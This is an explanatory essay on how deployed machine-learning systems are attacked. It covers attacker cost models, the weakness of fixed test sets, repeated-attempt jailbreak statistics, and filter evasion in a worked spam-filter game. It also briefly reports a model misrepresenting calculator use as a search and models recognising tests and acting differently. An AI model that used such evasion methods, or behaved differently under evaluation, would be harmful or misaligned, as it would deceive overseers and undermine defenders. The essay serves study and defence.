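# Why deployed machine-learning systems are probed and exploited by live adversaries

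## Why people attack a model once it is in use

Developers build a machine-learning model by fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. They fit a spam filter to old messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, a fraud detector to past card payments, and a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to a very large body of text. Organisations now use such models to decide which messages arrive, which payments clear, which posts rank high and which requests a chatbot answers. Some people gain when a model decides wrongly, and some of them look for inputs that cause these errors. Adversarial machine learning is the study of what they do. An attacker is anyone who chooses inputs to make a system behave in ways its operator does not want, whether a criminal, a commercial rival, an ordinary customer or a tester paid by the operator. The defender is whoever builds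 or runs the system and wants it to behave as intended.

### The assumption that deployment breaks

The standard theory of machine learning, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2016), assumes that every example is drawn from one fixed but unknown probability distribution, D. The developer chooses the model that makes the fewest errors on a training sample and then measures its error on a separate test sample. That measurement predicts performance in use only if the inputs in use also come from D. The distribution can be arbitrarily complicated, but it must not change, and in particular not in response to the model.

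*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms treat the source of the data as independent of what the data miner does. For medical images this is often close enough to the truth, since a tumour does not change shape because a hospital has bought new software. Spammers, however, change their messages to get them delivered. The paper named spam, fraud and intrusion detection among the fields where this assumption is far from true, because an adversary there manipulates the data to produce false negatives, which are harmful inputs that the classifier lets through.

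Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of fraudsters who discover that one huge transfer raises an alarm and switch to several smaller ones. They also tested a standard spam filter by adding to each spam message a single word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. The filter's accuracy fell from 0.886 to 0.761, and its false-negative rate rose from 19 to 50 per cent on average, with wide variation across 100 repetitions. The false-positive rate (harmless messages blocked) did not change, because the attacker had no reason to alter legitimate mail.

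Papernot and colleagues trace a further difficulty to the theory itself, whose guarantee covers only the average error under D. Inputs of a rare kind hardly affect that average, so a model can get almost all of them wrong and still score close to 100 per cent, and an attacker can choose to send only those inputs.

However, it takes effort to shift the distribution of harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models this effort as a penalty proportional to how far the attacker's worse distribution lies from the ordinary one, as measured by relative entropy. The worst case a defender has to fear is then the distribution the attacker finds optimal after accounting for that penalty.

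### When an attack pays

In the simplest version of that calculation, each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts. If E is the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success, then E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the attacker always makes one attempt and has to start again with probability 1 − p. This gives E = 1/p, so the first success costs c/p on average. If the attacker can reuse a successful input, and V is the total value of all its uses, the attack is profitable on average when V is greater than c/p.

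A system that fails only once in a thousand attempts can still be worth attacking. If each attempt costs one cent, a success costs $10 on average, so an attacker who stands to gain $50 from it can expect to profit.

Multiplying both sides by p turns the condition into pV > c, which compares the expected gain from the next attempt with its cost. This comparison is the same before every attempt, so a run of failures is no reason to stop unless the attacker concludes from it that p is lower than it seemed. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models how attacking and defending strategies spread through a population, and reaches the same inequality from the defender's side. Attacks on defended targets become unprofitable once the chance of blocking them reaches one minus the ratio of cost to benefit. If an attempt costs one cent and the prize is $50, the defender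 must block 99.98 per cent of attempts to reach that point.

The defender can raise c, lower p or reduce V. Raising c to ten cents increases the expected cost of a success to $100, as does lowering p to one in ten thousand. Doing both increases it to $1,000. Fast patching reduces V without changing c/p. If a working input earns $2 a day, the attacker needs five days to recover the original $10, so a defender who closes the hole after three days leaves the attacker with a $4 loss.

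In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to the workings of the deployed systems they examined, which had millions of users. Attacks seldom succeeded the first time, even when the attacker knew every software component and every parameter of the model. The team therefore recommended that a system stop answering after several bad inputs, which makes each further attempt more expensive. The added expense is hard to generalise. *Security Without Detection* (2025), which studied networked devices rather than machine learning, estimated that 10,000 attempts against one such defence would cost an attacker about $147, or 1.5 cents each, but the total ranged from $1.10 to $312 depending on the assumed price of computation.

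*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) studied how defences lower p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, for attacks on payments that AI agents make to online services. Without defences, attackers got back between 17 and 610 times what they spent, depending on the model. With defences, none of 500 attempts succeeded, and the projected return was less than the attacker spent. The paper notes that this result is still consistent with a success probability of up to 0.6 per cent. At a cent per attempt, a success could then cost as little as $1.67, so when attempts are this cheap, even a test with no successes may not rule out profitable attacks.

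Machine learning compares worst with ordinary software when it comes to patching. Evtimov and colleagues found that programs using a model's outputs often relied on those outputs following a particular pattern, so engineers could not simply swap in a corrected model, and known vulnerabilities stayed open for long periods. Leaving the model unchanged and putting separate defences in front of it worked better, and engineers could change those defences quickly.

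The formula c/p also assumes that attempts are independent. When they aren't, the true cost can be higher or lower. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that copies of the same attack on the same target typically all fail or all succeed, so repeating a failed attack rarely helps. An attacker who learns from failures, however, pays much less than the formula predicts. Suppose that a system has three filters in a row and that a new input has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all three at once is one in a thousand, as in the $10 example. But in Lohn's model of a learning attacker, a filter once beaten stays beaten, so the attacker needs about ten attempts per filter, or about 30 in all, at a total cost of 30 cents.

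Detection saves the defender in that model. Lohn supposes that every attempt carries some risk of discovery, and that discovery lets the defender repair everything the attacker has broken. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5 per cent chance of detection per attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is less than 5 per cent. Doubling the detection rate reduces it to about one in a hundred million. These figures apply to intrusions into computer networks and assume complete repair, which Evtimov and colleagues found to be slow for machine-learning models.

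### What attackers want, and which systems attract them

V need not be money. A spammer wants a message to pass a filter, and a fraudster wants a payment to clear. Others want data, and by querying a model they can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, or reconstruct part of it. A competitor may want the model itself and try to get a cheap copy by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Sellers and political campaigners want a favourable ranking. Some attackers want a prize, since researchers have run competitions that reward whoever degrades a model the most. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that curiosity and ideology drove many early attacks on the internet, and that states attack for reasons of national security. For such attackers V has no market price,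 so a defender who counts only money will misjudge them.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers' aims by what the attack damages. An availability attack keeps other users from getting timely service, an integrity attack makes the model produce the outputs the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. In slides on the same scheme, Vassilev also lists misuse, which means deliberately getting round the restrictions an owner has placed on a generative system.

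Several features of a system raise V or lower c/p before anyone has looked for a flaw. The most important is probably the number of identical copies, because an input that works on one works on all. Carlini and colleagues write the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, less the cost of finding the weakness and developing the attack. An attack on an application with 10,000 users probably costs less to develop than one on an application with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers target the popular one. Carlini and colleagues also argue that language models will make weaknesses cheap to find, which will erode the protection that obscure software has now. A successful method may also keep its value for a long time. According to *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018), attackers in conventional computer security reuse the same exploits for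 almost two years before replacing them at scale.

Instant feedback also helps attackers, because they can see whether an input worked and adjust the next one. This makes the learning attacker of the three filters possible. Attacks are also more attractive when accounts are cheap. *Community Notes*, the fact-checking scheme on the social network X, uses volunteers' ratings to choose which notes to show. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) calculates the cost of manipulating it as the sum of training a model, acquiring accounts and casting votes, with no term for loss of reputation. Any account with a verified phone number and six months of activity can contribute, contributions appear under an automatic alias, and an attacker can abandon the account afterwards. When the worst penalty is losing a cheap account, the penalty adds almost nothing to c.

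*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that an attack that reaches millions of people is hard to miss, so it alerts defenders and attracts imitators who compete with the attacker for the same victims.

### When attackers strike and what they know

Attackers can interfere with a model during training or once it is in use. In a training-time attack, or poisoning, the attacker plants or alters training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the finished model misbehaves. Attacks on a model in use leave the model unchanged. Their most common aim is evasion, which means finding an input that the model gets wrong. The added word in the spam experiment is a simple example. The two kinds of attack overlap when a system keeps learning from the inputs it receives. Papernot and colleagues note that attackers of spam filters and intrusion detectors have often used ordinary-looking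 inputs to shift such a model gradually.

An attacker's knowledge of a model matters as much as the timing of the attack. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data, and black-box if the attacker can only send queries (single inputs) and see the responses. Grey-box attacks lie between the two; the attacker may know the model's design, for example, but not its parameters. An attacker who has the parameters can compute directly which change to an input will push the output in the desired direction. An attacker with only query access has to estimate this from many responses, and Evtimov and colleagues report that this generally takes far more queries. Rios Insua and colleagues think attackers almost never have full knowledge in practice, except perhaps insiders, but attackers do have it whenever a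 developer publishes a model's parameters.

An attacker's ignorance of a model gives it limited protection, because the attacker can learn about it by sending queries. Sending queries to find out where a system fails is called probing. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked instead how an attacker could learn just enough about a classifier to beat it. They found efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of an input, and showed that these methods worked on real spam data.

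Two kinds of attack on models in use are specific to language models. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model serves someone other than its user. A jailbreaker needs access to the model, but someone planting instructions may only need to put text where the model will read it.

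### Flaws that nobody exploits

People attack a flawed model only if they can gain from its wrong outputs. A hobbyist's classifier of garden birds may be as easy to fool as a bank's fraud detector and still never be attacked.

Attackers often leave an exploitable flaw alone because the attack would lose money on average, once they count failed attempts and the expense of finding victims and collecting the proceeds. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Turning access into money is also difficult. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* describes how banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with a stolen password also needs an accomplice to pass the money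 on irreversibly, and such accomplices are scarcer than stolen passwords.

A defender who sees no attacks cannot tell whether nobody wants what the system protects or an existing defence has made attacks no longer worthwhile. In the second case, removing the defence may bring the attackers back. *Security* (2018) makes this point about software defences in general and suggests running each defence only part of the time, as a middle way between keeping old defences for ever and dropping them because of one quiet year.

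## What a fixed test set does not measure

A fixed test set is a collection of inputs that the tester chooses without regard to the model being tested and does not change in response to it. To score the model, the tester draws m inputs from D, the distribution of ordinary inputs, runs the model on each and divides the number of errors by m. As m grows, this fraction converges to r, the model's error rate under D, which is also the probability that the model gets the next ordinary input wrong.

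Accuracy on a fixed test set weights every input equally. A model that scores 99.9 per cent on 10,000 inputs gets ten wrong, and its score is the same whether those ten are garbled messages that nobody would send or ten versions of one profitable fraud. Ordinary users run into such errors by chance, about once in 1,000 inputs, but attackers keep sending inputs until the model gets one wrong, and then they can send that one again.

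### Many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, that chance is about 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and about 95 per cent after 3,000.

The 500 failed attacks on AI agents' payments could not rule out a success probability of 0.6 per cent. By the same formula, at that rate, all 500 attempts would fail about 5 per cent of the time.

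*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures, and points out that this number can differ tenfold or more between models with similar benchmark scores. A test of 1,000 inputs will usually find no failures in either a model that fails once in 10,000 queries or one that fails once in 100,000. Over a billion queries, the first model would fail about 100,000 times and the second about 10,000.

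For language models, p also varies from one request to the next. Suppose it averages 0.001 because one request in ten has p = 0.01 and the model never complies with the rest. Then 1,000 attempts at each request will succeed for about 10 per cent of requests, instead of the 63 per cent expected if every request had p = 0.001. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which all N attempts fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. If that share is 40 per cent after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, it falls to 0.4 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 16 per cent, after 1,000.

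Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three automated jailbreak methods, two models and two automatic judges of success. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests on which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which effectively assumed that a request would never succeed if 100 attempts had failed, was off by 12.04 points. The ranking of attacks also depended on the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the spelling of a request worked less often on the first attempt than prompts from a model trained to write jailbreaks, but had succeeded on more requests by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, by one judge's count, the spelling changes had succeeded on 93 per cent of requests and the trained model on 75 per cent. A test that allows one attempt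 per request would therefore rank the two methods wrongly for an attacker willing to make many attempts.

### One failure, repeated

So far we have assumed that each attempt is independent of the last. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that research on attacks had paid too little attention to what happens when this assumption fails. Most of that research started with a random test image and looked for the small change that would do the most damage to the model's answer. An attacker who can also choose the starting image may not need to change it.

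In the simplest attack of this kind, the attacker sends ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, then keeps sending that same input. If the model's error rate on ordinary inputs is r, finding a mistake takes 1/r inputs on average, so the error rate over all m of the attacker's inputs is about (m − 1/r)/m. Goodfellow's example is an image classifier with an error rate of 2 per cent. An attacker with 10,000 inputs needs about 50 to find a mistake and reaches an error rate of about 99.5 per cent. For a model with a test score of 99.9 per cent, the search takes about 1,000 inputs, so the attacker reaches an error rate of about 90 per cent over 10,000 inputs and 99.9 per cent over a million. The model's test score stays at 99.9 per cent because the test set includes the repeated input at most once.

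Reducing r only delays this. To keep the error rate under attack to 5 per cent over 10,000 inputs, the classifier would need an r of about one in 10,000, and Goodfellow thinks many tasks are too ambiguous for any classifier to do that well. Even then, a longer deployment would undo the gain. Adding randomness to the model's answers helps somewhat, because a mistake may not recur, but the attacker can keep a tally and repeat the input that fails most often. If the model is wrong more than half the time on even one input, the attacker can get that error rate by repeating it.

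Goodfellow proposed that a model should keep changing after deployment, even each time it runs, so that an input that fooled it once may not fool it again. To show that this can help in principle, he described a classifier that memorises every input and declines to answer when it sees one again. The attacker then has to find a new mistake every time, and the error rate falls back to r or below.

Goodfellow called this a "hello world" example and listed its weaknesses. Such a filter would refuse a legitimate message the second time it arrived. Attackers could add small variations to each copy, and anyone with a private copy of the model could collect thousands of different mistakes in advance and use each one once. The paper reports no experiments. Goodfellow was fairly confident that successful defences would need models that change, but doubted that change alone would be enough. He also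 expected defenders to need limits on queries, human labels for suspicious inputs and models that can decline to answer.

The danger also depends on how safely an attacker can search for an input that works, and on how specific the wrong answer must be. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance risks arrest with each failure, while someone trying to get a fake political image past a detector can upload candidates from anonymous accounts, and almost any damaging image will do. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer has a harder task. For example, a speech recogniser can output so many different sentences that waiting for it to produce a chosen one by accident is hopeless.

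### Drift and response

Inputs also change without any attacker. People take up new slang, shops launch new products and spending rises before holidays. This natural drift would happen whatever model the operator used, so the input distribution at time t can be written as D_t. An adversarial response, such as the fraudsters' switch to smaller transfers, depends on the model in use, f, so the distribution is D_t(f) and changes again when the operator replaces f.

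Retraining on recent data works well for natural drift. A filter that learned from last month's messages is a month out of date, and weekly retraining reduces the lag to a week without affecting how the language changes. When attackers respond to the model, recent data contain the methods that worked against the old version. Once the new version blocks those methods, attackers have a reason to switch to ones the data do not contain. Frequent retraining still shortens the time each method works, but it also prompts attackers to change methods again.

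*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) criticised research on drift for treating all changes alike, whether or not an adversary causes them. It also pointed out that when a classifier accepts only a narrow range of inputs, attackers who probe it learn to stay inside that range, so their inputs look like legitimate ones. The defender then has trouble noticing the attack and has little data for training a classifier to tell the two apart. Sethi and colleagues proposed hiding from attackers how much some features matter, so that an attack that gets through still stands out.

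*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how much retraining helps a jailbreak detector, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Weekly retraining on the detector's own verdicts on new queries reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 to 0.3 per cent, while the detector blocked 0.1 per cent of harmless queries.

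Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. When an attack is wholly new, the detector labels it harmless and is then trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore added a monitor that combines a suspected jailbreak with requests already known to be harmful and checks whether a chatbot complies. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector did, but it caught some new kinds that the detector had missed.

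Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were responding to chatbots' safety training, so the change the detector faced was closer to natural drift. The 0.3 per cent figure therefore probably makes retraining look more effective than it would be against people trying to beat the detector itself.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

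Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that so many people use language models that behaviour very unlikely to appear in testing will still appear in public use. Testing a billion queries before release is too expensive, so researchers have tried to predict rare failures from small samples.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) replaced a yes-or-no result for each test query with an estimate of p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if every answer so far has been safe. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted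 a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. An evaluation of 1,000 queries reaches about as far as the one-in-1,000 query, and the extended line gives an estimate for the one-in-100,000 query.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries per substance written by a language model. From evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases, and in 86 per cent when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. An underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability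 of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer.

The forecasting method used by Jones and colleagues assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation. The simulated adversaries did not adjust their queries after seeing the model's answers, and the researchers left open how accurate the forecasts would be against adversaries who do.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail even without such adversaries. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models tested. The forecast depends on the top of the distribution staying close to a straight line, and on the evaluation containing the kinds of input that cause the worst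 failures in use. If one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, an evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion queries will contain about a hundred. When common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for the missing inputs. An attacker who adapts makes it harder for the evaluation to cover the worst inputs, since he is looking for kinds that the developer did not think to test.

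To reduce forecast error, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the model so that its worst failures matched the forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60.

Other recent work reduces the effort needed to measure p. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make a fine-tuned model fail more often in a controlled way, measure the higher rate and extrapolate back to the original one. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, they estimated failure rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the model unchanged and devote more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading for a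 failure. Both methods improve estimates of p for a stated source of inputs, but neither predicts what an attacker will send.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has tried using real traffic as a source of test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay method in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations held with an earlier model, and the researchers count the bad replies. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of difficult prompts, on the categories that both covered. For GPT-5.4, its estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming they would stay the same as the previous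 model's. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was 21 times more common than predicted.

Replay fixes one problem with conventional tests, which is that a model may recognise them and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of the real conversations. However, a replay of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and past conversations cannot contain an attack that nobody has yet tried.

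### How published attacks lose their value

Another weakness of public attack sets is that developers can train on them. A model that has learned to refuse 500 published jailbreaks will do well on those 500, even if it is no better at refusing new ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It can happen without anyone cheating, because published prompts also end up in training data by accident.

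*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that screen prompts on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the published prompts, fell from 91.0 per cent accuracy on those to 33.8 per cent on the new ones. With 145 prompts, chance variation is about 8 percentage points either way, too little to explain a 57-point fall. Overfitting to the published prompts is a likely explanation, because another model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points, which suggests that the new prompts were not simply much harder. The paper does not prove, however, that Qwen3Guard-8B had trained on the published prompts.

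A larger test set reduces random error but does not remove the bias caused by contamination. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they should not answer, gives a formal argument. Let Δ be the amount by which contamination has shifted the expected score away from the true value, and ε the largest error the tester will accept. If Δ is greater than ε, the score on n questions is off by more than ε with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2n(Δ − ε)²). With a shift of 10 points and a tolerance of 5, that probability is at least about 84 per cent for 500 questions and 99 per cent for 1,000.

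Benchmarks also become outdated as the world changes. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports that early network-intrusion datasets became obsolete within two years, but researchers kept using them for more than a decade. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cites an assessment that found most public benchmarks have almost no longevity, and notes that the prompts and scoring programs of the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks are public.

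One response is to keep producing new questions. *RefusalBench* generates them with 176 procedures for altering existing text. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) builds its prompts from a group of development models and a stock of attack methods, so the set can be rebuilt as new models and attacks appear. Ten of 13 models that were not used to build the set failed on it more often than the development models did on average. Fresh prompts make memorisation less useful, but *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests that models may also gain from familiarity with a benchmark's format. The prompts also stay fixed during the test, whereas an adaptive attacker would change them in response to the model's answers.

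### What fixed sets measure well

Developers still need fixed tests for regression testing, in which they run the same inputs after every change to a system. If an input that used to pass now fails, the change broke something. Old attacks belong in the test set even if the model has trained on them, because attackers keep using methods that work, and an update can reopen a vulnerability that an earlier one closed.

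Fixed sets are also good for comparing systems. Suppose two spam filters disagree on 60 of 10,000 messages, and one of them is right about 50 of the 60. Their scores differ by only about 0.4 percentage points, but the developer has strong evidence about which is better on ordinary mail. If each filter had been tested on different messages, a gap that small could easily have been chance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* notes that without a common test, attack success rates are hard to compare because benchmarks differ in their prompts, attacks, judges and scoring rules.

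An average over D is the right measure of harm to ordinary users, since most people do not rewrite their messages to suit a filter. A large sample of harmless messages gives a direct estimate of how often the filter wrongly blocks them, provided the sample resembles real traffic. Goodfellow noted that his memorising classifier would refuse almost nothing on a standard benchmark, where inputs seldom repeat, but could refuse a good deal of real mail, where one message goes to many people.

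## A formal game between a spam filter and a spammer

A defender who wants to predict how attackers will respond to a model needs a theory of how they choose their inputs. Dalvi and colleagues proposed one in 2004 by treating spam filtering as a game between a filter, which labels messages, and a spammer, who alters spam so that the filter will label it legitimate. They worked out the spammer's best response to an ordinary filter (the choice that gains the spammer the most against that filter) and then the filter's best response to that spammer.

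### What each player stands to gain

The filter's designer assigns a value to each combination of the filter's label and the message's true class. In the experiments, a correct label scored 1, letting a spam message through scored −1, and blocking a legitimate message scored −10, −100 or −1,000, because losing real mail is much worse than seeing an advertisement. The model also includes the cost of measuring each feature of an input, which is negligible for spam, but in counter-terrorism a measurement may need staff and expensive equipment. The designer wants the filter with the highest expected value after the spammer has made his changes.

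The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing for one that doesn't. Each change to a feature has a cost, and the cost of a disguise is the total for all its changes. The cost need not be money, since a sales pitch becomes less persuasive as the spammer rewrites it. He cannot alter other people's legitimate mail. Unlike the attacker in the c/p formula, he knows exactly how the filter works, so his first attempt succeeds and his only cost is the disguise.

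### The cheapest disguise

The filter in this game uses naive Bayes, then a standard method for filtering spam. For each word in a message, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. This logarithm is positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each kind of mail. Under this assumption, the filter can add up the words' logarithms and the logarithm of the overall ratio of spam to legitimate mail to get the log-odds that the message is spam.

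The values the designer assigns to each outcome determine the threshold for blocking. In this example, a correct decision is worth 1, delivering spam is worth −1, and blocking a legitimate message is worth −10. If a message is spam with probability q, blocking it is worth q − 10(1 − q) on average, and delivering it is worth (1 − q) − q. Blocking is better when q/(1 − q) is greater than 5.5, which means a log-odds score above about 1.7.

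Suppose the filter receives the message "cheap pills order today", and there are five legitimate messages for every spam message. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the absence of a word barely affects the score.

| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| One spam per five legitimate messages | −1.6 |
| cheap | +2.1 |
| pills | +3.0 |
| order | +0.9 |
| today | +0.3 |
| Total | 4.7 |

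The spammer has to lower the score by 3.0. He can add words at a cost of 1 each, and the best available are "linguistics" (−1.3), "seminar" (−1.2), "grammar" (−1.1) and "attached" (−1.0). The first two lower the score by only 2.5, but the first three lower it by 3.6, to 1.1, and the message gets through. The odds are still three to one that it is spam, but that is not high enough to risk blocking a real message. Adding the three words costs 3 and getting through is worth 20, so he adds them. If getting through were worth only 2, he would leave the message unchanged and the filter would block it.

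A higher penalty for false positives makes it easier for the spammer to evade the filter. With a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to 3.9, and adding one word is enough to get the message through. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 6.2, and the message gets through unchanged.

When all added words cost the same, the spammer adds the strongest first. When costs differ, he must find the lowest-cost combination of words that reaches a target score, which is a version of the knapsack problem. No fast exact method is known for it. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole steps and built the solution up from those for smaller targets. This method is usually fast and can be made as precise as needed.

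### From a message back to its originals

To catch disguised spam, the adversary-aware filter has to know how often spam looks like the message in front of it once the spammer has made his changes. If x′ is the message received, this is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum runs over every message x that the spammer would have turned into x′, plus x′ itself if he would have sent it unaltered. The frequencies for legitimate mail stay as they were.

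Suppose the filter receives the seven-word message from the example. The spammer could have started with the four sales words and none, some or all of the three added words, then added any that were missing. If each of the three added words occurs in 1 per cent of spam, a message with none of them is 99³, or about 970,000, times as common as one with all three. Together, the eight possible originals are exactly a million times as common as the one with all three. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the score rises from 1.1 to 14.9 and the filter blocks the message.

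A real vocabulary allows too many possible originals to check one by one. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the cheapest disguise for some original, it is also the cheapest disguise for every message between the two. The filter can therefore start with messages that differ from x′ by a single change, and their total gives a lower bound on the sum. In the example, that bound gives a score of about 6.8, still well above the threshold. The lower bound also worked well in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments.

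### Results on a linguists' mailing list

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. The value of 20 for a success meant that the spammer could afford up to 20 added words at a cost of 1 each. In a second version he paid by length and could add up to 200 characters. In a third he could not add anything, but could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. With the false-positive penalty at 10, the two filters missed these numbers of spam messages:

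| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, equal cost | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, cost by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got all the spam past the ordinary filter. On the designer's scale, where 1 is perfect, that filter's average value per message fell from 0.93 to 0.66, while the adversary-aware filter scored 0.94 under the same attack. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 messages, probably nearly all of them among the 94 that the ordinary filter had missed before the attack. The spammer had no need to disguise those 94, so they contained no added words to detect. Replacing words with synonyms worked better against the adversary-aware filter, perhaps because it removes evidence of spam without adding words that look out of place.

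The adversary-aware filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. The ordinary filter blocked two, while the adversary-aware filter blocked none when the spammer added words and one when he used synonyms. A spammer who follows the model disguises any message that the ordinary filter would block, if he can, so an undisguised message that looks like spam is probably legitimate.

Raising the false-positive penalty to 1,000 made both filters more lenient. The ordinary filter then missed 165 spam messages without any attack, and the adversary-aware one missed 164 after the spammer added words and 229 after he used synonyms. In a second collection, where more than half of the 1,431 messages were spam, the attacks lowered the ordinary filter's average value below zero, meaning the penalties for its mistakes outweighed the rewards for its correct labels.

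### Why the repeated game never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue after each side had moved once, using the version in which every word the spammer adds has the same cost. In each round, the spammer trained his own naive Bayes copy of the current filter on that filter's labels, then added the words that the copy scored as most legitimate. The filter then adapted to the altered spam. The adapting filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average value kept alternating between two levels.

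The cause was that words became less useful to the spammer once he used them and more useful again after he stopped. Suppose he adds one group of words, A, in the first round. These words are now common in spam, so the next copy of the filter no longer scores them as legitimate, and he switches to another group, B. The A words then disappear from spam and start to look legitimate again, while the B words no longer do. In the following round he goes back to A, and he keeps alternating, each time dropping the words the filter has just learned from.

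In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, so the alternation would stop. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists, and that an algorithm can find it reasonably fast, if turning one message into another either costs exactly one unit or is impossible. They gave several reasons for not computing one in general. The calculation requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player has. The number of possible filters is also enormous. With only five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible messages and 2^32, or about 4 billion, ways to label them, and the best general algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the number of filters. Finally, an equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which Dalvi and colleagues thought highly unrealistic for spam. Standard game theory doesn't explain how to play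 against an imperfect opponent.

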